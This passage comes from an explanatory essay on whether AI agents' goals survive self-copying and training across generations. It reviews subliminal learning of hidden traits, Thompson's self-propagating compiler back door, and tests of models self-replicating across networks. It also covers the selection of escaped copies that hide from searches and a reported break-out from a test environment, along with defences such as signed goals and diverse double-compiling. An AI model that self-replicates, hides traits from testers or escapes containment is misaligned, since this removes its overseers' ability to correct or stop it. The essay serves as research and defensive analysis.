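*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which agents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by scoring whole branches of the agents' family tree. Scoring a branch could reveal an edit that looks good in one agent and harms its descendants, but only if the score measures that harm.

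### Traits hidden in training data

A successor can also inherit traits through training, when a student model learns from the output of a teacher model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a trait can pass between models through data unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The experimenters tell the teacher that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and train the student on about 10,000 of the remaining sequences. In some experiments, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

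According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that this works as long as teacher and student started from the same base model. Their explanation is that two models with the same initial weights respond to training in related ways, so learning to match the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. The effect matters for lineages because successors often share a base model with their predecessors. An operator could read all the training data and find no sign of what it passes on.

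Later results conflict on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one case, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when it had none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

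Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did see the effect when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. They also saw it between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and designs. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in the comparison group did. The median increase among these students was 35.3 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

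Some models were good teachers but poor students, and others were the opposite, so the effect of a handover can depend on which model teaches. A test in which a new model teaches an old one would not reliably predict the result of the reverse handover.

Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. In the most successful version, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as before training.

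A preference for an animal is a limited proxy for a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that when a teacher loves owls, the experiment doesn't show whether the student has acquired that preference or only the concept of owls. A student primed to mention owls will name them when asked for its favourite animal, whether or not it prefers them. A successor to the research agent might similarly write about failed results more often without being any more inclined to look for them.

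### Ten generations of a preference for owls

Most work on subliminal learning stops after one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran three separate lineages for ten generations each. The first model in each lineage learned to prefer owls from 90 written examples. It then continued number sequences, and a filter removed any output that contained words. A fresh copy of the base model trained on the rest and produced numbers for the next copy. No weights passed between generations, so the preference had to pass through the numbers every time.

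The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The next generation did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated base model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers.

The preference faded much more slowly after the first handover. From the first student to the tenth, each generation kept about 90% of the previous rate on average. Extrapolating from the first handover, which kept 55.6%, would have predicted that only 0.3% of answers would mention owls by the tenth generation. The same method could equally overestimate the persistence of a goal that survives the first handover well but fails later.

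These lineages were atypical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three first models because much of their output passed the filter. In a fourth lineage, the first model answered mostly in words, so the filter left almost nothing for its student to learn from, and the preference disappeared. Apart from the filter, nothing selected among models or their output.

The tenth generation also had a hidden form of the preference for owls. When the experimenters removed the model's usual standing instructions, it stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still differed from the base model's in the direction typical of the teachers that preferred owls. The experimenters then added the tenth generation's usual internal difference to the base model's activity, and the base model began to mention owls even without the standing instructions. A descendant can therefore carry a trait, possibly including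 an unwanted goal, that its behaviour does not show during a test.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, warn that similar failures in several descendants do not by themselves prove that the failures were inherited, because the descendants may share another cause. If ten copies of the research agent all become hasty, they may have inherited haste from their parent or learned it separately from the same reviewers. Deleting the parent's notes would help only in the first case.

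### Repeated training on a model's own output

Open text also tends to preserve a trait or let it fade. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, hopelessness or cynicism about human nature, and repeatedly trained them on their own writing. The team counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in the fourth cycle or later. According to Vo and colleagues' summary of the results, traits mostly faded or held steady, and writing quality fell in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger.

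This fits linguists' findings on iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's output. Learners fill gaps according to their own biases, so over many generations the language moves towards what learners find most natural. If language models behave similarly, an unusual goal will fade sooner than one close to what the base model would do anyway.

Repeated training can also damage a model's general abilities, a problem researchers call *model collapse*. *Break Step* (2026) followed eight small models that trained on their own output for at least three generations. Five changed slowly, but the other three lost coherence, and some of their output turned into word lists or switched between languages. A measure of variety did not detect this failure because no two garbled samples were alike.

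Collapse is a different problem from a changed goal. An operator would soon notice a collapsed successor to the research agent, because it could no longer check results. A successor that kept its abilities but lost the goal of being accurate would be harder to detect.

### Judges that choose the training data

In the chains of owl-loving models, students trained on everything that passed a simple filter. Developers also build loops in which a model generates its own tasks or a judge picks its best answers, and the model then trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested models that alternated between inventing programming tasks and solving them. Over 200 training steps, the models gradually became less likely to respond safely to harmful requests, whereas the agent that learned to give refunds changed suddenly. Safety could fall even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

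*Value dynamics* is the study of how such loops change a model's values. When a judge picks the answers, it selects answers and not agents, but the arithmetic of selection still applies. Suppose a model writes six answers to each question and the judge keeps two. If some trait of the answers follows a bell curve, the average for the kept answers differs from the average for all six by about

0.95 × r × s,

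where s is the standard deviation of the trait among the answers and r is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences. This is the selection term of the Price equation, applied to answers.

Suppose the research agent's answers recheck 70% of doubtful results on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The judge favors short answers, and careful answers tend to be long, so its preferences correlate at −0.5 with care. The kept answers then recheck about 65%. If training brings the agent to the level of the kept answers, its recheck rate falls by almost five percentage points in one round, even though care is not one of the judge's criteria.

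The change slows as the answers become more alike. If the standard deviation falls to two points, the next round lowers the score by only about one point. The judge's preferences are the same, but it has less variety to act on, so an operator who sees the change level off might wrongly think that the judge has become harmless. Adding answers from the original model would restore the variety, and a judge that favoured care could then reverse the damage.

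Short runs with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters are consistent with this. The variety of the answers and the judge's correlation with a value in the first round were good predictors of the value's level four rounds later. Most of the change happened in the early rounds.

The forecast fails when the correlation changes during the run. The judge compares the model's current answers, which change with training. A judge that tends to pick short answers might pick careless ones at first, and later pick careful ones if the careless answers become long and rambling. Such changes made the same value rise in some runs and fall in others, even though the runs differed only in their random numbers.

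## What is known of self-copying software outside the laboratory

Computer viruses attach their code to other programs or documents, and worms spread from one computer to the next on their own. Both have been copying themselves across other people's computers for decades, with no experimenter setting their mutation rate or deciding which of them reproduce. They therefore offer the longest record of what happens to a program's function when it multiplies outside the laboratory.

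### Viruses that change their code but keep their function

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) looked for evolution in about three decades of malware, or harmful software, and found very little. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone, and as far as the researchers could tell, people had designed all of them. Many viruses do differ from one copy to the next, because their programmers gave them routines that disguise the code from scanners. Copy fidelity in these lineages is close to zero, but each copy still does what its ancestor did. The opposite happened with Hasegawa's program in Avida, whose descendants carried a nearly perfect description that no longer had any effect.

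Accidental changes are rare because ordinary computers copy files almost without error, and most errors break the program. In programming languages made for artificial life, between a few percent and tens of percent of mutations leave a working program. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, far fewer do. If, for example, one copy of a virus in a million contains an error, and one error in 200 leaves a virus that can still spread, then only one copy in 200 million is a viable variant.

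*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of malware to ecological succession, in which one community of plants replaces another. New kinds of malware displaced old ones as computers changed and antivirus software improved. This is selection, but people write most of the variants, and a lineage can be displaced without any change in its function.

### Macro viruses and inherited accidents

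The clearest exceptions are the Word macro viruses of the 1990s. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, and a macro virus copies its macros into other documents. A fault in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted some of these macros, creating thousands of new variants that antivirus researchers such as Vesselin Bontchev had to tell apart. Many variants still worked because the original viruses contained instructions to continue after an error, so Word often skipped the damaged parts. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, a variant could keep spreading as long as the one command that copied its macros was intact.

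Reproduction depends only on the copying machinery, as in von Neumann's design, so a macro virus with 20 commands, only one of which copies it, could lose the other 19 and still have descendants. Iliopoulos and his co-authors don't count how many variants lost their intended function, so the case can't show how fast a purpose decays. It does show that accidental changes can be inherited in ordinary software if the software tolerates errors.

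Macro viruses picked up one another's code. When two of them infected the same document, their macros could combine into a single set, sometimes with the document owner's own harmless macros. Later copies contained the combined set. Agents that read and save each other's notes could exchange parts of their goals in a similar way.

At least one virus gained an advantage by accident, when damage to an inessential part of the CIH virus produced a variant that could still reproduce but that most scanners missed because they looked for particular code. Iliopoulos and his co-authors argue that changes in appearance alone make no difference to a virus's reproduction, but this holds for scanners that recognize behaviour, not for the ones that missed the CIH variant.

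They knew of no malware that had evolved new functions from such accidents over many generations, and cited the virus W32/Zellome as a failed attempt to build one that could. They thought a better design was feasible, but added that evolution might mostly make such a virus less harmful, as often happens in biology.

### Thompson's compiler

Software can also pass on a function that its source code does not contain. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write and read into the machine code computers run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so the old version translates the source code of the new one.

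Thompson began with a harmless case. In the programming language C, the symbol \v stands for a control character whose number is 11. The first compiler to support \v needs the number 11 in its source code. Once that compiler exists, a programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v, and the old compiler will fill in the number. Every later compiler treats \v as 11, although the number no longer appears in the source.

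A hidden purpose can pass down the line in the same way:

1. Thompson adds code that makes the compiler recognize the program that checks users' passwords. Whenever it translates that program, it inserts a back door that also accepts a password of Thompson's choice.
2. He adds code that makes the compiler recognize the source of a compiler. Whenever it translates one, it inserts both of these additions.
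3. He translates the altered source and installs the resulting compiler.
4. He deletes both additions from the source. The installed compiler puts them back into every new compiler that it translates.

Reading the source code of the compiler or the password program reveals nothing wrong with either, in this generation or any later one. In von Neumann's terms, the source is the description and the old compiler is the constructor, which adds something the description leaves out. A comparison with the output of a second, independent compiler can reveal the addition, but comparing descriptions can't.

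The hidden function lasts only while the compiler can recognize its successor. If programmers rewrote the compiler so thoroughly that it couldn't, the next version would not contain the function. A language model that helped to build its successor might not have this weakness, since it could understand the purpose of training code regardless of how it was written. Subliminal learning doesn't need recognition, since the trait passes through unrelated data.

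### Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

A virus spreads by following a fixed routine, but a language model can work out how to install itself on a machine its developer never considered. Developers and governments therefore test models for this ability. Most tests measure only whether a model can make a working copy, not what happens to its goal afterwards.

In early tests at Fudan University, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a running copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 90%. The models only had to start the copy in a separate file system. The critique *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* also points out statistical gaps in this work. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, which has 86 tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, starting a copy on another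 computer, and keeping it running there. The five leading models they tested did well on many parts but did not yet pose a credible threat.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on models small enough to run on household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process in a simplified test. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimated from the past rate of improvement that small models would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026. They expect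 a self-copying program of this kind to spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point of control.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experimenters' own software had launched the programs, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". The criticism is fair for real networks, since the tests don't show that a model could spread through protected machines. The instruction to spread matters most for goal fidelity, because it made copying the programs' goal. Their success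 therefore doesn't show whether an agent with some other goal would copy itself, or whether its copies would still pursue that goal.

Nolan reports one result on inheritance. When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights of such a program need not change between generations, because each copy can carry them along or download them again from a public source. Its notes would change, and they could alter its goal as well as its skill, but the experiment measured only skill.

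A goal has little time to change in a fast-growing population. If every copy makes one new copy every three days, a single program becomes about a million in 20 doublings, or 60 days. The average copy is then only ten copyings away from the original. If each copying preserves the goal with 99% probability, about 90% of the million still have it. Most of the change would come later, after the population stopped growing and new copies could only replace old ones.

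### Agents made to reproduce

People have also released agents that are meant to reproduce. The best-known case is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the blockchain company Phala Network set up as an experiment in AI evolution. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes the rules. Each agent has its own digital token, which people can buy and sell. When the token's total value reaches a threshold (500,000 at the time), the agent may have two children. When the value falls too low, the agent "dies" and its remaining money goes to its parent. People who hold the parent's tokens vote on the characteristics and purpose of its children.

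In principle, Spore.fun has everything Darwinian evolution requires. But the voters can give every child a new purpose, so an ancestor's goal survives only if they keep choosing it. Selection acts on the token's price, which may depend more on how much attention an agent attracts than on how well it pursues any purpose. If the research agent's lineage followed these rules, a child that announced exciting results could attract more buyers than one that reported failures. Spore.fun had produced at least three generations by the time of this account, too few to show a trend.

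*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes agents whose genome is a structured text file they inherit. The design keeps this file and the agent's memory in a sealed area of the processor, protected from whoever owns the computer. An attacker might still break the hardware's protection, or might plant false information in the agent's memory, since sealing the memory does not control what the agent itself stores there.

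An earlier project produced a self-copying program on the Ethereum blockchain. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) reports that the program worked when its makers ran it in 2022. They wanted artificial agents that live for themselves rather than serve as tools, and they hoped for open-ended evolution. But they ran the program on a public test network, where it did not have to earn real money to survive.

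### Whether deployed AI already evolves

These cases are small, but AI systems in general also multiply, because developers copy and modify models that succeed and abandon those that don't. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armed forces will subject AI to natural selection. An agent that gets more done with less supervision is more useful than one that keeps asking for permission, so a cautious developer falls behind a less cautious one. Over time, Hendrycks expects this to favour agents that deceive people and gain power, even if no developer wants them.

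The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that this process resembles domestication. Natural selection produced selfish animals because nobody chose which ones would breed, whereas people choose which AI systems to copy and mostly want obedient, helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing without supervision could become a grave danger.

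In *Evolvable AI*, the April 2026 PNAS article that introduced the breeder and ecosystem conditions, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the breeder condition can gradually become the ecosystem condition. Companies may select for docility, but the platforms that use their models may select for engagement, and criminals may select for the ability to attack. Where anyone can download and modify a model, no single breeder controls selection.

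Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people with no central programme is still breeding. Medieval farmers and dog owners produced many kinds of dog this way because they wanted different things. A model that a criminal has adapted for attacks does harm because the criminal wants it to. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine selects its agents by benchmarks that people chose. Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter that PNAS published in July.

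#### Whether breeding can preserve control

Müller and his co-authors see an important difference between AI and farm animals in what people select for. Breeders selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that more intelligent systems will be better able to deceive people and escape control. Even an organism with little intelligence can manipulate another, as the rabies virus does when it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

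Boudry gives chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for ability for decades, and programs that easily beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than the first ones. This shows that programs can become more skilled without becoming harder to control, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board. It has no opportunity to mislead its developers about its work or start copies of itself, as a research agent might.

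In the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, a charge for output also lowered accuracy, so selection for one trait can change another. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and output length had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong when the experimenters replaced agents at random, so it came from the language model rather than selection. No one has shown a similar link between intelligence and resistance to control, but a breeder who doesn't know which traits are linked can't be sure of changing only the intended one.

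Boudry also argues that deception doesn't currently help a model spread, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. This retraining reduces the deception that companies can detect. Müller and his co-authors' point that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour applies here. Boudry concedes it, but replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics.

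#### What would happen if copies escaped

Both sides expect attempts to destroy escaped copies to favour the ones that are hardest to find. Suppose a million copies are running, and one in 1,000 belongs to a variant that hides well. Each search removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. After one search, the hidden variant makes up about 5% of the survivors, and after two about 71%. Only about 350 copies are left by then, but if they multiply again, most of their descendants will be good at hiding.

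Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably escape one day, but expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have contained computer viruses, the closest comparison, for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with viruses is weaker than it looks because people write nearly all new viruses, as Iliopoulos and his co-authors found. Defenders have kept up with human authors, but they have not yet had to do so for long against software that improves by itself.

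In their reply to Boudry's letter, Müller and colleagues say that models have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. A reader of Boudry's second essay pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape shows that supervision can fail, but evolution would also require the escaped system to leave copies that differ from one another and can themselves reproduce.

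#### Selfish drives and lost goals

Boudry's deeper objection is that AI systems don't have goals the way animals do. An animal has a lasting drive to survive because many generations of its ancestors survived. A language model has narrow, task-specific targets, and whether it deceives a particular user has no effect on its future copies. Boudry thinks real drives would have to come from programmers or from a very long period of blind selection.

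This is a good argument against assuming that AI systems will develop a will to dominate. It is less reassuring about goal fidelity, because a lineage can lose its goal without developing such a will. In Pilgrim and colleagues' study, the lineages lost accuracy even though no agent knew that it could go bankrupt, so none could have schemed to survive.

Domestication doesn't preserve an original goal either. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by changing what the animals were inclined to do. If Boudry is right about deployed AI, its goals will follow the preferences of the people who select it and be only as stable as those preferences. One of Boudry's readers observed that the effects of domestication can outlast the breeder's control. Feral dogs still wag their tails and rarely behave like wolves. Escaped AI systems might also keep much of their trained behaviour at first, but selection would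 then favour any change that helped them spread.

#### How close the danger is

The two sides disagree less about policy than about timing. Müller and his co-authors want people to keep complete central control of AI reproduction, and argue that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. Boudry distrusts this precautionary reasoning, which has delayed useful technologies such as nuclear power, but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and his co-authors ask whether the world is approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 first spread. Boudry objects that the virus's lineage had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, while AI systems have never been outside human control.

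Rana and Singh propose that regulators measure how far a deployed system can evolve, in addition to how capable or biased it is. They also want regulators to examine the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

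## Methods that make copies exact, and how well they work

Computers already copy files almost without error, and engineers have methods to catch and repair most of the errors that remain. The research agent's operator could use these methods to keep the agent's 8,000 bits of goal text unchanged for a very large number of generations. But these methods protect files, and a copy's goal also depends on whatever else it inherits and on where it works.

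### Detecting a changed file

A *cryptographic hash* is a number of fixed length, often 256 bits, computed from a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number. To check a copy, the agent computes its hash and compares it with the original's. If an accident has changed the copy, the chance that two 256-bit hashes still match is about 2^−256, or one in 10^77.

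A hash can't repair a damaged copy, but the agent can discard the copy and make another. At the earlier rate of one faulty copy in 125, an agent needs about 1.008 attempts for each good copy. Rejecting faulty copies raises the chance that the text is still exact after 1,000 generations from 0.03% to almost 100%. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a similar safeguard for self-copying robots, in which a checksum, a simpler kind of fingerprint, serves as an activation key. If the checksum is wrong, construction stops or the machine marks itself for disposal.

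A hash gives less protection against deliberate edits, because an agent that rewrites the goal text can also compute a new hash and pass on both. A *digital signature* prevents this. The operator signs the hash of the approved text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key can sign a different text. A copy in the thousandth generation can therefore check that its goal text is the one the operator approved, without trusting any of its ancestors.

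A signature gives no protection unless the copy's code checks it with the right public key. An old signature also remains valid after the operator replaces the text, unless the text includes a version number or an expiry date.

### Repairing errors

In *majority voting*, an agent keeps three copies of its text and gives each bit the value that at least two of them have. A wrong bit gets through only if two or three copies are wrong in the same place. If each copy is wrong there with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of this is

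3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

or about 3p² when p is small. An error rate of one in a million becomes three in a trillion, and the research agent gets a faulty text about once in 42 million copyings instead of once in 125.

The agent has to vote in every generation to get the full benefit. If it copied the three texts separately for 1,000 generations and voted only at the end, the result would contain an error about 2.4% of the time. Voting in every generation reduces this to about 0.0024%. But voting can't correct an edit that a parent makes to its text before copying it, because all three copies contain the edit.

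*Error-correcting codes* need less storage. The Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a particular group of data bits is odd or even. If one bit flips, the agent can tell which one from the checks that fail, and flip it back. A code can correct e errors in a block if any two valid blocks differ in at least 2e + 1 places, because the damaged block is then closer to the original than to any other valid block.

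Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, review such codes for a machine that would copy itself on the Moon from local materials. One standard spacecraft code adds 32 check characters to 223 characters of data and can repair up to 16 damaged characters anywhere in the block. The research agent's 1,000 characters would fit into five such blocks, with 160 extra characters instead of the 2,000 that voting needs. Engineers can also apply one code on top of another, which reduces the error rate exponentially while the resources needed grow only linearly.

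Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, suggests stronger coding for critical instructions, such as the number of offspring. The research agent's operator could do the same for the 10-hour limit, because one flipped bit there does so much damage. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that codes may only slow evolution, since some error will eventually get through if a population keeps growing.

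### Checking the compiler

Copying a goal text exactly helps little if someone has tampered with the program that acts on it. One defence is a *reproducible build*, in which different people compile the same source code and get identical machine code. Anyone can then check whether a published program matches its published source. This check does not expose a back door like Thompson's, because everyone who uses the altered compiler gets the same altered result.

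Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described this kind of attack in 1974, ten years before Thompson's lecture. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for it from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences. The tester needs the source code of the suspect compiler, the source code of its parent (the compiler that supposedly built it), and a second compiler that does not contain the same hidden addition. The test has three steps:

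1. The tester compiles the parent's source code with the second compiler. This gives a new version of the parent, without anything that was hidden in the old one's machine code.
2. The tester uses the new parent to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
3. The tester compares the result with the suspect compiler's machine code, bit for bit.

The new parent's machine code may look very different from the old parent's, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But the two parents should behave alike and therefore produce the same output from the same source. If the result matches the suspect compiler, that compiler contains nothing that is missing from its source code. A mismatch may be due to a hidden addition, or it may have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the time of day into its output.

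Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small, deliberately corrupted one. The test only compares machine code with source code, so someone still has to read the source to check whether it is harmless.

An operator could use this test on the tools that build the research agent's ordinary code, but not on its language model. Retraining the model by a different method would not give identical weights, so a bit-for-bit comparison would fail even if nothing was wrong. Training data can also carry a trait that no reader would notice, as in subliminal learning, and retraining on the same data could reproduce the trait instead of exposing it.

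### Instructions that become useless when altered

Out of concern about self-copying machines, the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, recommended in its 2000 guidelines that such a machine encrypt its building instructions so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". A single wrong bit in the encrypted text would turn the whole text into noise when the machine decrypted it, so any copy with an error would fail.

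Encrypting the goal and the copying instructions together as one text addresses the main weakness of von Neumann's design, in which an error in the goal does not stop reproduction. Damage to either part destroys both, so an agent that loses its goal can no longer copy itself. If the goal were encrypted separately, an agent could lose it and keep reproducing.

The cipher has to mix the whole text, because with some common ciphers one wrong bit in the encrypted text changes only one bit in the decrypted text, and a 10-hour limit could still become a 90-hour one. A language model might also respond to garbled text by guessing a goal from its notes, so the agent needs code that stops it when decryption fails.

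Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes another proposal, a "broadcast architecture" in which a transmitter sends encrypted instructions to machines that store none of their own. Every machine receives its instructions from the same original, so errors can't build up over generations, but a mistake in the original reaches every machine at once.

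### Resetting copies to a saved state

Copies that learn can't stay identical, but an operator can replace them before they change much. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes this for emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. An operator would save the state of one emulation and examine copies of it with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. The operator would then run copies of an approved state for a short time and replace them with fresh ones, so that experience could not gradually change their values.

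The research agent's operator could likewise start every copy from the same tested notes and delete each copy after a week. Each copy would then be one step from the original, however long the work went on. A reset has to happen before the agent's behavior changes. The customer service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds behaved steadily for 50 rounds, so a reset every 40 rounds might have prevented the change. Resetting an agent also does not remove what it has written elsewhere, and a fresh copy that reads its predecessor's reports may pick up the same habits.

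The main drawback of resetting is that it also erases what the copy has learned. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new state once the emulation has learned what it needs. But each new saved state is another generation that may have changed, so it needs testing again. Shulman also expects strong competition to push emulations towards alterations that make them more productive at some risk to their values. A lineage that always returned to its original state could therefore lose out to less cautious ones.

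Every copy would have any fault that the tests miss. Shulman notes that identical, regularly reset copies could staff a police force that protects a democratic constitution or one that maintains a permanent totalitarian state.

### When the checker fails

The program that checks for errors can itself develop errors. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) discusses this difficulty for self-copying machines. If each agent inherits the checker, the parent's checker can examine the offspring's before the offspring starts and catch an ordinary copying error. The greater danger is a fault or an edit that disables the checker in a running agent, because that agent can then pass on any error, including the broken checker.

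Selection could make this worse, because agents that skip checking reproduce faster if checking takes time. In Hintze's experiments, two extra characters were enough to turn off mutation in a line of code. An equally small change could turn off a check.

A checker on a separate machine, which the agents can't alter, avoids this problem. But it protects only the copies it checks, so an agent that can start copies elsewhere can bypass it. Someone also has to keep that machine working.

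### The dispute over self-copying space probes

Since 1980 astronomers and engineers have argued about whether exact copying could work over a very long chain of copies. That year the physicist Frank Tipler argued that an advanced civilization could explore the Galaxy with probes that copy themselves at each star they reach. Because no such probes seem to be here, he concluded that no such civilization exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilization would never build them, because a mutation might make them multiply without limit.

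Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, agreed with Tipler and thought a simple checksum might be enough to stop any mutated copy from working. Wiley's best evidence is ordinary computer memory, which must refresh every bit many times a second and very rarely leaves an error uncorrected.

A simple checksum may be too weak for a survey of the Galaxy, which Wiley estimates would require roughly 100 billion copies. At the research agent's rate of one faulty copy in 125, 800 million of them would be faulty. A 16-bit checksum misses about one error in 65,000, so it would miss about 12,000 of these. A 256-bit hash would almost certainly catch every faulty copy.

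Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, raised a different problem. A probe has to build its offspring from physical parts, and slightly inaccurate machines make slightly worse machines, "without a single bit being changed" in the instructions. In Kowald's simple model, a probe of generation n works at a fraction

S(n) = q^n

of full function, and reproduction stops when S falls to 0.1. If each generation loses 5%, q is 0.95 and the line ends after about 45 generations. With stars five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home.

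Kowald accepts that better engineering could prevent this. Living cells face the same problem because the structures that build their proteins are partly made of protein, but above a certain accuracy their error rate stabilizes. The same could happen with probes that measure their parts against a fixed standard. For example, if each probe inherited half of its parent's loss and added five percentage points of its own, the loss would level off at ten points. Kowald claims that nobody would make probes this accurate, because designers with limited lifespans would prefer ones that reproduce quickly.

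In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) replied that error-correcting codes can make copying as accurate as a designer wants. However, these codes protect instructions, while the errors in Kowald's model occur in the probes' parts. Ellery also calculated that probes with two offspring each would need only 24 generations to fill the Galaxy. If function fell by 5% per generation, the last generation would retain 29% of it, which is enough to reproduce in Kowald's model.

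But the figure of 24 comes from counting offspring, without considering distance. Ellery's probes at first travel about ten light years per trip, so 24 trips would cover only 240 light years of a Galaxy 100,000 light years across. Crossing the Galaxy in ten-light-year trips would take 10,000 generations. With three-copy voting, the research agent's goal text would have only about a 0.024% chance of changing over that many generations. Ellery is therefore right about the instructions, but the machinery would need a separate remedy.

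Software agents don't have to build physical parts, so Kowald's limit does not apply to a lineage that copies all its files exactly. But a similar loss can occur when a language model has to teach its offspring, as in Hintze's experiment.

### What exact copying leaves open

Comparing hashes checks whether the bits match, but the same bits can have a different effect in a new setting. If computers become ten times as fast, a limit of 10 hours allows ten times as much calculation, even though the goal text hasn't changed. Likewise, the tool for removing names from customer records became unsafe on medical records with the same code.

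Exact copying also preserves mistakes, and a signed text that contains a mistake passes every check. The operator can sign a corrected version, but only after someone notices the mistake by other means.

The hardest choice is how much a copy may learn. Ellery and Eiben would fix the connection strengths in their machine's neural networks before it starts work, so that its behaviour stays known. They admit that this creates a dilemma, because circuits built on the Moon will differ slightly from one another and need some adjustment to work properly. They doubt that a designer could allow learning and still fully control where it leads. They think partial control is worse than none, because it gives an illusion of control.

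The research agent's operator faces a similar choice about the agent's notes, tools and memory. Freitas and Merkle warn that a self-copying machine becomes less safe as it gathers information from more sources and passes more versatile memory to its copies.

### Agents with signed goals

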